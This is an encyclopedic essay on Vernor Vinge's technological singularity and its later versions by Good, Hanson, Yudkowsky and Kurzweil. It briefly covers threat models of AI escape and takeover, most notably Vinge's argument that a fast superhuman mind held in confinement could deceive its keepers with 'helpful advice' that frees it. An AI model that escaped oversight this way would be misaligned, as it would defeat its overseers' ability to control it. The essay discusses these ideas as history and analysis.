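# Vernor Vinge's technological singularity and what others made of it

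## What did Vinge mean by the singularity?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history at which people, or their machines, create minds more intelligent than any human being. From then on those minds would drive technical progress, and the models that people now use to think about the future would stop working. The phrase comes from Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American mathematician and computer scientist who taught at San Diego State University. He also wrote science fiction, and the idea came partly from his difficulty in setting believable stories far in the future. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later applied the term to accelerating technological progress and gave it a date, and in 2025 and 2026 several technology leaders announced that the singularity had begun. Vinge's version was narrower than most of these because it required the creation of greater-than-human intelligence.

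### From a 1982 panel to the 1993 essay

Vinge first used the term in 1982, on a panel at an AI conference at Carnegie Mellon University. He recalled this in a 2008 interview, which Orban published after Vinge's death in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024). He first used the term in print in a column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, a magazine of popular science and science fiction. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces the passage. Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then pass through a change as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He complained that this made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible. He said that a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress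 enough to keep the world intelligible.

Vinge (1993) gave the full statement ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an address to VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored on 30 and 31 March 1993. *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version that winter as *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), and some of the changes matter. Vinge dropped the abstract, which contains the essay's most quoted sentence. He also cut the words "From the human point of view" from his warning that all the previous rules would be discarded. Those words had hinted that the change might look different to someone else. Later quotations from the essay follow the symposium text.

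Secondary accounts often get this history wrong. The website Afflictor credits the 1993 essay with coining the word, and History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* misdates the *Omni* column to January 1993. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge listed the 1983 column as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity." NASA helped pay for the meeting and published the essay in its proceedings, but the argument and the dates were Vinge's, not NASA's.

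### The argument of 1993

Vinge started from computer hardware, which had improved for several decades along what he called an "amazingly steady curve." He expected it to match and then pass the raw power of the human brain. He thought software would be the tricky part, with many false starts, so he expected self-aware machines only once the hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain.

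He then listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a single intelligent entity.
- The link between person and computer becomes so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

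Only the first is an AI project in the usual sense. Vinge called network and interface research intelligence amplification, and he thought it was very likely an easier route than pure AI because evolution had already solved the hardest design problems in people. He believed the process had begun, since a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test in existence. He proposed chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, tools to make groups cleverer than their members, and direct links into the brain, which would help stroke victims even at 100 bits per second. He had hoped to find a safer path in this research but admitted that he had not. Amplified individuals might form a "rather sinister elite", and people have evolved a taste for deadly competition that a machine built from scratch might lack.

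Vinge next argued that minds better than ours would invent things faster, and that one of the things they could invent is a still better mind, "on a still-shorter time scale". He supported this with an analogy to evolution. In natural selection, designs are tested when living things survive or die. People can run the test in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations at far higher speeds, Vinge argued, would open a gap as large as the one between people and other animals.

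Vinge called this event a singularity because, once such minds exist, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

In the abstract, Vinge predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. Those thirty years ended in 2023. He gave a wider range in the body of the essay. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had already been promising such things for thirty years, always as thirty years away, so Vinge gave specific dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He attached no probability to this range. He still called it reasonable in notes he wrote in 2003 for a later reprint (Vinge, 2013, *Technological Singularity*).

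The essay runs together two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that better minds will make better minds, ever faster. The second is that people cannot foresee what such minds will do. Either could be true without the other. A runaway process can have a predictable result, as an explosion does, and a single superior mind that never improved itself could baffle everyone while progress continued at its old pace. Vinge's comparison with natural selection supports only the first claim. For the second, he compared people's position relative to the new minds with that of animals relative to people.

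### Von Neumann and Good

Many accounts credit the idea to John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who died in 1957. According to an encyclopedia text on EncycloSearch, he was the first to use the concept of a singularity in a technological context, and Orban said much the same to Vinge in 2008. The evidence is one sentence in *John von Neumann*, a 1958 obituary by Ulam, his friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could no longer go on in its familiar form.

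So von Neumann used the word before Vinge did. Vinge quoted the sentence himself, but read it as being about ordinary progress that becomes too fast to live with. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", he wrote, and without it he foresaw only a glut of technical riches that nobody would properly absorb. In 2008 he went further and told Orban that progress would probably never become too fast for people to follow unless someone created or became something smarter than a human. The order of events also makes it less likely that Vinge borrowed the word from von Neumann. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge said he had looked for precursors while working on the 1993 essay, a decade after the panel.

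Vinge's debt to I. J. Good is plainer. In 1965 Good, a British mathematician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

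Good's argument contains almost all of Vinge's runaway claim, as Vinge acknowledged. But Vinge complained that Good had not explored its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that the machine Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Good had described a very fast process that might still leave people in charge, and Vinge added the loss of control and foresight.

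### What the word was meant to convey

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly. Often something becomes infinite there, as 1/*x* does at *x* = 0, but this isn't required. The function |*x*|, which removes any minus sign from a number, is 0 at *x* = 0, but its slope jumps there from −1 to +1, and nobody who had seen only the left-hand side could work out the right. Vinge (2005) explained in a talk that he meant this looser sense, a place where some regularity is lost and "Not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". In 1998 he had already called the suggestion of infinity probably the greatest weakness of the name. He rather liked the alternative name "the transcendence", apart from its religious connotations.

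The other source is the physics of black holes, though the image in the 1983 column is slightly inaccurate. The singularity is at the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity break down. The event horizon, a surface from inside which no light or other signal can escape, keeps an outsider from seeing it. The failure of our models resembles the singularity, but the part of Vinge's idea that people remember, that we cannot see what comes next, resembles the horizon.

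A horizon also depends on where the observer is. Someone falling through the horizon of a very large black hole would notice nothing special on the way. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, made a similar point to Vinge at the 1982 conference. He agreed with everything except the word "singularity", because he thought the transition would be smooth and intelligible to anyone who took part. "I intend to ride that curve", he said. When Vinge told Orban this story, he allowed that the unintelligibility might not matter if people became smarter on the way. His claim that the future is unpredictable therefore applies to people as they are now.

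### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge argued that nobody could keep a superhuman mind locked up. Eric Drexler, the theorist of nanotechnology, had suggested confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results safely. Vinge replied by asking readers to imagine being held prisoner by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year for the prisoner would be about 32 seconds for the masters. If the prisoner needed five years to devise "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free, the masters would have less than three minutes to become suspicious.

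He called this "weak superhumanity", meaning a human-like mind that runs faster. "Strong superhumanity" would be a mind better in kind. To explain the difference, he imagined a dog's mind sped up a millionfold, which would get through a thousand years in just under nine hours. "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" he asked. He added that a cleverly rewired dog mind might be another matter, which suggests that the wiring matters more than the speed. Vinge could not say exactly what strong superhumanity would be like. He guessed at minds that exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and that copy and merge pieces of themselves, so that the size of a self changes with the problem it is working on.

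Vinge thought most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, a human-like mind that runs faster. This is a problem for his own argument, because such a mind would have human-like thoughts, which a patient person could follow afterwards. Deep unpredictability requires the strong kind, about which he said the least.

### Could anyone prevent it?

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that even if every government understood and feared the danger, work would continue, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. He used the same reasoning against building rules into the machine, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than rivals without them, and competition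 would favour those rivals.

This argument works better for the early steps, each of which benefits whoever takes it, than for the last one. Vinge himself said that no one could use a strongly superhuman mind as a tool, so a government that believed him would gain nothing by winning the race to build it. The argument therefore assumes that governments will see the benefit and disbelieve the warning. That assumption is not absurd, but he did not defend it. He did think people could have some influence over how the singularity begins. He observed that small causes trigger avalanches, though it may not be clear which nudge is the right one. In the 2003 notes, he wrote that a "hard takeoff", over in a few hundred hours, would leave almost no room for planning, while a "soft takeoff" over decades would leave room for it.

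Vinge's prediction was conditional, and he took seriously the possibility that the singularity would not happen. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants estimated that hardware as powerful as a brain was ten to forty years away, but a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assume. On that view, the machines of the day were less powerful than a brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. If the minority was right, or if philosophical critics of machine intelligence such as John Searle were, Vinge expected hardware performance to begin levelling off early in the 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. The result would resemble what the biologist Gunther Stent had forecast in 1969, a comfortable "golden age" that is also the end of progress. Stent had said that the development of transhuman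 intelligence would invalidate his forecast.

Vinge later decided that he had missed the strongest objection, which was about software. People might have enough raw computing power and never learn to organise it. He put this as a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. If that held, increasing hardware from a thousand units to a million would only double what software could do, and doubling it again would take a trillion units. Vinge did not claim that the law was true. He used it to suggest watching whether the builders of large systems stayed with conventional software engineering or turned to methods more like biology, since only the second would point towards a singularity.

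A talk to the Long Now Foundation, which promotes very long-term thinking, worked the failure out in detail. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which huge software projects collapse, demand for better chips dries up, and by 2040 old programmers wander about their retirement homes asking where the singularity went. Three long futures might follow:

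- *A Return to MADness* revives the nuclear standoff of the Cold War ("MAD" is mutually assured destruction), with environmental stress making it worse.
- *The Golden Age* is Stent's world, with a smaller and richer population.
- *The Wheel of Time* is a cycle of disasters and recoveries.

He found the third much more plausible than the second. He also still thought the singularity the likeliest outcome that was not a catastrophe.

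### The 1998 debate

Vinge stated the unpredictability claim most strongly in *Wired* in 1995, saying that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". Elon University includes the quotation in a collection of early predictions. To test claims like this one, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and an open discussion followed from 6 to 20 September 1998 on the email list of the Extropians, a group that favoured using technology to go beyond human limits. Vinge remarked that people who heard the idea had usually balked at human-level machines. The participants mostly accepted such machines and objected to the claim of unknowability.

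Hanson attacked the comparison with animals, for which Vinge had liked to use a goldfish. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand people because it cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and already have several sciences of mind. They should therefore be able to grasp a higher mind at least in general terms, if slowly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that if nothing about the world after the singularity can be known, nobody has any reason to try to make the transition go well, since no present action has a foreseeable effect on it. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, observed that prediction only requires finding some futures more probable than others, not certainty, and that the laws of physics and the limits of computation rule some futures out for any mind.

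Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years a more level-headed picture had grown more plausible to him. In that picture, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, and sit on top of an enormously better version of what people call intuition. He then reduced his position to two points, that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

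This claim is much weaker than "completely unknowable", and it is easy to accept, partly because it rules out so little. Hanson accepted it but objected to the timing. *Singularity* (Hanson, 1998) says most thoughtful people would grant that descendants with a billion years to work in might become very hard for us to imagine. Vinge was proposing that much change within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Hanson took the supporting argument to be that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster, and he offered two facts against it. Progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster over the twentieth century without much effect on the rate of progress. These are good objections to an argument from speed alone, but they do not address strong superhumanity, and history has no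 examples that would settle that case either way.

Vinge allowed that his forecast could be wrong. During the debate, in *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) ranked the outcomes in the order he would bet on them, with a very hard takeoff first and no singularity at all second, the latter because people would fail to manage the complexity of software. He also moved away from his mild wording. By 2007 he was saying that events after the singularity were as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm", and in 2008 he told Orban that he was probably more on the side of the event horizon than most people.

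Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the thirteen commentators and later a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, afterwards gave an example that shows how much of the claim holds. A weak chess player watching a grandmaster play an amateur cannot predict the grandmaster's moves, because anyone who could would play just as well. Yet the weak player can predict with great confidence who will win. Greater intelligence makes a player's actions harder to predict but can make the outcome easier to predict, provided the observer knows what the player is trying to achieve. The rules of chess supply that goal, but Vinge's essay contains nothing that would establish the goal of a mind better than ours.

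## How did the idea pass from science fiction to the Singularity Institute?

Most science-fiction writers ignored Vinge's complaint that the singularity made a believable far future impossible to write. The few who took it seriously needed a way to keep ordinary people in their stories.

### Ways round the problem

In *Marooned in Realtime*, which *Analog* magazine serialised in 1986, Vinge's characters miss the singularity because they are inside stasis fields, where time stops. They come out to find an Earth with nobody on it, which the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor* entry compares to an abandoned playground. The survivors argue over whether humanity moved on to something higher or something killed it, and Vinge never settles the matter.

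Vinge had to change the laws of physics to combine interstellar adventure with superintelligence in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). In the novel, intelligence cannot exist at the galaxy's core. Earth lies further out, in the Slow Zone, where only limited AI works and nothing travels faster than light. Beyond that, machines can be superhuman and ships can travel faster than light. Godlike minds called Powers live at the outer edge.

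Marc Stiegler's story "The Gentle Seduction" (*Analog*, April 1989) depicts the transition instead of skipping it. An ordinary woman accepts a series of modest improvements, starting with a pill that mends her back. Much later, a pill that builds a computer in her head no longer seems outrageous to her. Moravec had made a similar point to Vinge in 1982, when he told him that the change would be intelligible to anyone who took part.

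Stiegler's story also contains an early change in the term's meaning. In the passage that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces, a character explains that the singularity will come when technology changes so fast that "the effort to keep up with the change will overwhelm us". The definition doesn't mention greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge later rejected the same reading in von Neumann's remark. The story appeared six years after the *Omni* column and long before Kurzweil made the word famous, so the confusion between speed and superintelligence that Kurzweil spread had begun before him.

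The Scottish writer Ken MacLeod treated the singularity as a political problem. A character in *The Stone Canal* (1996) promises that people will one day control it as they learned to control fire. *Best 1998 Adventures (8)* (Glenn, 2020) describes *The Cassini Division* (1998) as a novel in which a socialist military force guards humankind against "post-humans" whose goals it cannot understand, and plans to strike them first. In *MacLeod's Cassini Division*, Hanson (2000) told his fellow Extropians that "People like us are clearly the bad guys in the book".

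Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) follows one family through the whole transition and shows the superhuman economy mostly from outside, through relatives who can no longer keep up with it. Stross had little patience with writers who used the idea less carefully. In an interview excerpted in Canavan (2008), he complained that the singularity had become "a substitute for magic pixie dust that could do anything". This is a fair criticism of much of the fiction, because an author who has said that nobody can understand what a superior mind does can make it do whatever the plot requires.

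### "The rapture of the nerds"

In the Rapture that some Protestants expect, Jesus takes the faithful up to heaven and leaves everyone else behind. The joke that the singularity is the same story for programmers goes back at least to MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division*, from which Shalizi took the phrase "the Rapture for nerds" in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*. MacLeod usually gets credit for the phrase, but he may not have coined it. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), Stross said MacLeod had told him he picked it up elsewhere. People who quote the line also tend to forget that the novel's narrator is sneering at her enemies, who turn out to have been right, since they did become post-human and are conscious.

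Critics have serious reasons for comparing the singularity to a religion. Believers expect a sudden and irrevocable change that abolishes death, and they tend to expect it in time to benefit. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, observed that people who predict a utopian future always predict that it will arrive before they die. The novelist Bruce Sterling (2004) made a different complaint in *The Singularity*, a talk to the Long Now Foundation. He called the idea an "end-of-history notion" and reserved "the Rapture of the Nerds" for its passive followers, who saw no need to persuade voters or raise money because they expected the trend in a smooth line on a graph to bring about the singularity. Stross (2018), in *dude you broke the future*, was blunter: "if it looks like a religion it's probably a religion". Some sympathetic scholars accept the resemblance. Hughes, in *The Politics of Transhumanism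 and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, describes transhumanism as a modern expression of ancient hopes that people could once voice only through religion and magic.

None of this refutes the argument, because whether engineers can build a mind better than their own, and whether that mind could then build a better one, does not depend on who wants it to be true. The comparison does give a reason to distrust beliefs that suit the believer, such as a predicted date just within his own life expectancy. The comparison also fits some versions of the argument much better than others. Vinge was not looking forward to being saved, and his 1993 essay listed human extinction among the possible outcomes.

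Defenders have often given a weaker reply. An early version of the Alignment Forum's entry on the subject said that believers in the singularity have no dogma, no required mystical beliefs and no penalties for unbelievers. This reply only disputes how closely belief in the singularity resembles religion, and a critic can always find another resemblance.

### The Extropians, and a word for the activists

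The Extropians made plans for the kind of future these stories described. Max More, a philosopher, had founded the movement in California in the late 1980s, and its magazine *Extropy* had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997, according to Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed*. Members wanted to live indefinitely, improve their own minds and shrink the state. In *The Tomorrow People*, McClellan (1995) described them to *Observer* readers as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" that hoped to privatise the oceans and the air.

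More (2001) reissued a glossary of the movement's vocabulary that he had last properly revised in 1994. It defines the singularity as a point when "our self-guided evolutionary development accelerates enormously", so that nobody can reliably conceive of anything beyond it. The entry credits Vinge and keeps his idea that the future past that point is unforeseeable. But AI is now only one of several possible causes, alongside nanotechnology, neuroscience and perhaps uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer), and the singularity is now defined as the acceleration itself.

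The idea fitted the movement awkwardly because Extropians believed in deliberate, self-directed growth without limit, while Vinge was describing a point past which nobody's plans would be reliable. When Extropy Online announced the 1998 debate on Vinge's concept, it quoted a description of the singularity as "a black hole in the Extropian worldview". It also asked whether the world would reach "infinite speed" around 2030, although Vinge's definition does not involve speed.

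An Extropian who wrote as Mark Plus coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the concept of a Singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted the word to mean something more demanding, so he asked Mark Plus for ownership of it, and Mark Plus agreed. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) redefined a Singularitarian as "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". He gave a rough scale on which helping when an opportunity comes along counts for 25 per cent, looking for opportunities for 50, and full-scale planning for 80. He excluded anyone who wanted a private singularity that left out the rest of humanity.

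He also expected the comparison to religion. One principle requires that the singularity be a "natural, non-mystical, technologically triggered event", and he asks anyone who thinks the singularity is also Armageddon to keep quiet about that. But a later principle, headed "Apotheosis", offers the prospect of "the true Utopia" and a life without end, which critics who called the movement a religion could cite as evidence.

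The activist meaning did not last. Kurzweil later used "Singularitarian" for anyone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life, a meaning closer to the 1991 one. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps jokingly, that the original activists might call themselves "elder Singularitarians".

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky first met the idea in a postscript that Vinge had written for his short story "Bookworm, Run!". By November 1996, aged seventeen, he was on the Extropians' mailing list and impatient with its members, who had discussed contacting someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine but had not done so. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, wrote to the person himself, explaining that "the concept of actually DOING something is apparently foreign to these people". Two days later he told the list how to present such approaches.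 *Re: Extropian Form Letter* (Twirlip of Greymist, 1996), a reply from a member whose pseudonym was adapted from Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, quoted his instruction to avoid the word "Extropian" because "we are packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon".

During the 1998 debate, Hanson wanted to discuss only Vinge's concept, so that the subject would stay fixed. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, refused. He saw the singularity as something that happens to a civilisation, and Vinge as "the person who noticed it", not its inventor. He accepted Vinge's elements of greater-than-human intelligence, unknowability and a change in the basic rules, and added positive feedback. Vinge had used the feedback argument in 1993, following Good, but Yudkowsky made it part of the definition, and it soon mattered more to him than unknowability did.

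In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its first purpose was to bring the singularity about sooner. This made sense given his belief at the time that a sufficiently intelligent mind would also be a good one. If that were true, more people would die with each year of delay, and waiting would have no benefit.

Within about eight months, Yudkowsky had begun to doubt that a superintelligence would necessarily be ethical. In the April 2001 revision of *The Singularitarian Principles*, he wrote, "There was a point where I was sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical". He still thought this "probably true", but he no longer knew whether people would recognise such ethics as kindness. He allowed that superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of humanity and might break people up for spare atoms,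 and he wondered whether they would be right to do so. In autobiographical essays published in 2008, he treated the whole line of reasoning as a youthful mistake. He had concluded that a mind's intelligence does not determine what it wants.

This reversed the institute's strategy, and its work shifted from building a powerful AI to finding out how anyone could build one safely. If intelligence does not guarantee good goals, somebody has to work out how to build them in, and quickly creating a mind with the wrong goals is worse than not creating one. Yudkowsky called the new project Friendly AI, meaning AI designed so that its goals are and remain good for people.

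### How the feedback is supposed to work

The urgency of that project depended on how quickly a machine could improve itself once it began. Yudkowsky (2007) supposed that each improvement in intelligence lets the improved mind find, on average, *k* further improvements of similar size. The speed of self-improvement then depends on whether *k* is above or below 1.

With *k* = 0.9, the first improvement leads to 0.9 more, those lead to 0.81, and so on, and the total approaches 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. With *k* = 1.1, each step is only slightly more productive, but the total grows without limit. The rounds bring 1, 1.1, 1.21 and so on, and the total reaches about 1,164 by the fiftieth round.

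How fast an AI improves itself depends on how long each round of improvement takes, as well as on how many improvements each round produces. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrated this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more. Because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged late, the neutron level doubled only every two minutes, and Fermi could let the reactor run for 28 minutes before shutting it down. If the same multiplier had come from the immediate neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that must wait for new chip factories before each improvement resembles the slow reactor, while one that rewrites its own software or takes over more computers has much shorter rounds.

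The main objection is that improvements get harder to find. Researchers make the easy ones first, and in many computing problems each further step in performance takes a multiple of the effort the last one took. Yudkowsky called the most severe case the "intelligence fizzle". In it, a mind that spends *w* units of work on improving itself gets back only the logarithm of *w*. Using base-10 logarithms, a million units of work would return 6, and reinvesting those 6 would raise the return to only about 6.000003. The worry is the same as in Vinge's half-serious law about software, but applied to intelligence.

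He replied, first, that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not become exponentially harder to find over that period. Second, people have never been able to use their discoveries to improve their own brains. Farming, science and computers all brought benefits, but nobody could use those benefits to speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could use its discoveries to speed up its own thinking.

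The second part is stronger because it identifies something new about machines. It shows that an AI's growth should be steeper than human growth, but not that *k* stays above 1 for long. The evolutionary evidence is weaker than it looks, because what was hard for natural selection may differ from what is hard for engineers, and because the evidence stops at human-level intelligence, while the dispute is about what happens beyond it. Yudkowsky called his own version of the comparison "incredibly oversimplified" and presented the rate of return as an open problem.

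He also considered a middle case, which he tentatively attributed to Hanson. The world economy already reinvests its discoveries and grows roughly exponentially, as if *k* were slightly above 1 and the rounds were slow. In this case, AI would join that economy and gradually speed up its growth, perhaps until it doubled every month to a year, and no single machine would get far ahead of the rest. The change would be drastic, but Hanson's model of such an economy uses copies of human minds running on computers and needs no mind smarter than a human's, so it contains no singularity by Vinge's definition.

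### Three schools under one name

By 2007 so many people were using "singularity" to mean different things that Yudkowsky sorted the meanings into three schools. Each school has a modest core claim and a much bolder "strong" claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies, including AI. | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
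| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the result will be stranger than most science fiction. | Predicting a superhuman mind takes a mind at least as clever, so the future beyond it is absolutely unpredictable. | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop. | Each improvement triggers more than one other, and intelligence shoots up until it meets physical limits. | Good, Yudkowsky |

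The three core claims support one another. Accelerating technology makes it more likely that somebody will soon build a better mind, a better mind would accelerate technology further, and both would make the future stranger.

The strong claims contradict each other. Yudkowsky's example was a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. Nobody can make that forecast if the event horizon thesis is right, and if the intelligence explosion thesis is right, the forecast is far too slow, because minds running at the speed of transistors would be doing the research. The strong forms of these two theses also conflict, because saying that intelligence will rise steeply until it reaches physical limits is itself a prediction about what happens after smarter-than-human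 AI arrives.

Yudkowsky complained that people mashed the schools together into "Singularity paste", but Vinge had partly combined them himself. Yudkowsky's table of advocates lists Vinge only under the event horizon, although Vinge's 1993 essay also argues for the runaway process and opens with the acceleration of technology.

### From the Singularity Summit to MIRI

The institute worked alongside the other schools. In 2006 it helped organise the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford University, with Kurzweil as a leading speaker. The conference ran until 2012 and brought the institute publicity and donors. It also put researchers who worried about the goals of future machines on the same stage as people who were mainly excited about exponential curves, so audiences had little reason to distinguish between the two groups.

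At the end of 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded. As part of the sale it agreed to change its name to reduce confusion between the two, and in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The new name suited the institute, which was then turning to mathematical research on how to make advanced AI safe.

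MIRI later lost confidence that this research would succeed in time. Since 2024 it has put most of its effort into persuading governments and the public to stop the development of superintelligence. In their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued that nobody knows how to give a superintelligent machine the goals its makers intend, and called for an international ban on building one. They still expected machines to surpass people if development continued. But since 2000 Yudkowsky had changed his mind about what goals such machines would have, and the institute he had founded to hasten their arrival had changed its purpose as a result.

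## How did Kurzweil turn the singularity into a curve with a date?

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for machines that read print aloud and software that recognises speech, came to the idea of the singularity by tracking computer prices. He tracked them because a product that takes years to develop has to suit the hardware on sale when it reaches the market. Vinge had given a range of years for the singularity without calculating it, whereas Kurzweil used a graph to calculate a date of 2045.

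### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil introduced his law in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and argued for it at length in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). The law rests on two feedback loops. Engineers use each generation of computers to design the next one faster. And as computing gets cheaper, people spend more on improving it, which raises the growth rate itself. Kurzweil thinks biological evolution works in a similar way and treats technology as its continuation.

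His best evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers spanning the twentieth century. For each one he plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, after inflation. The vertical axis is logarithmic, meaning each step up multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Steady exponential growth would make a straight line, but Kurzweil's line bent upwards. By his reckoning, computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He called this "double" exponential growth.

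A single technology improves slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as it nears its limit, which makes an S-shaped curve. Kurzweil accepted this, and in 2001 he predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019. But he pointed out that chips were the fifth technology on his chart, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. Each had taken over as the one before it stalled, and he expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to come next. Four such changes are decent evidence that engineers look for a replacement when they need one, but they do not guarantee that engineers will find the next one in time.

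Kurzweil also applied the law to progress in general. He estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every ten years, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. Ten years at twice that rate, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times, add up to 20,460 years. This claim is much weaker than the one about computers, because progress has no unit comparable to calculations per second, so nobody can check whether its rate doubled.

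### How he reached 2029 and 2045

To put a date on human-level AI, Kurzweil needed a figure for the computing power of a brain. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each, and by 200 calculations per second in each connection, to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023. If the computing power that $1,000 could buy doubled every year, a thousandfold error in the estimate would move the date by only ten years.

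Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, knew that hardware would not be enough and expected the software to come mainly from studying the brain. By his account, the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, and in the 2020s robots the size of blood cells would scan the brain from inside its capillaries. He expected good models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and, by 2029, a computer that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. No curve supports this part of the forecast in the way that the 49 machines support the hardware part, because scans can get sharper without anyone understanding what they show.

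Kurzweil got the 2045 date from a separate calculation, which compared new computers with all human brains. He now put a brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so ten billion people make 10²⁶. He calculated that by the early 2030s the world would be building at least that much computing power every year, but he did not count this as the singularity because it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and the world would be spending about $1 trillion a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000. Each year's new machines would then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

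Kurzweil did not explain why the threshold should be a billion. A threshold of a million would have made the date several years earlier, and a trillion would have made it later. He also treated computing capacity as if it were intelligence, although he had said that capacity does not automatically produce intelligence.

Kurzweil has kept both dates. He restated the forecast in 2024 in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, subtitled *When We Merge with AI*. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by 2029 an AI will do everything a human being can do, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI.

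### Kurzweil's singularity and Vinge's

In 2005 Kurzweil defined the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. Smarter-than-human minds are part of his account but not of this definition. Vinge thought such minds would cause the acceleration, but Kurzweil thinks it began with the first living cells and that the new minds are its latest product. He argues that progress would soon become too fast for human researchers to sustain, and that smarter, self-improving machines allow the old trend to continue, whereas Vinge and Yudkowsky expected those machines to break it.

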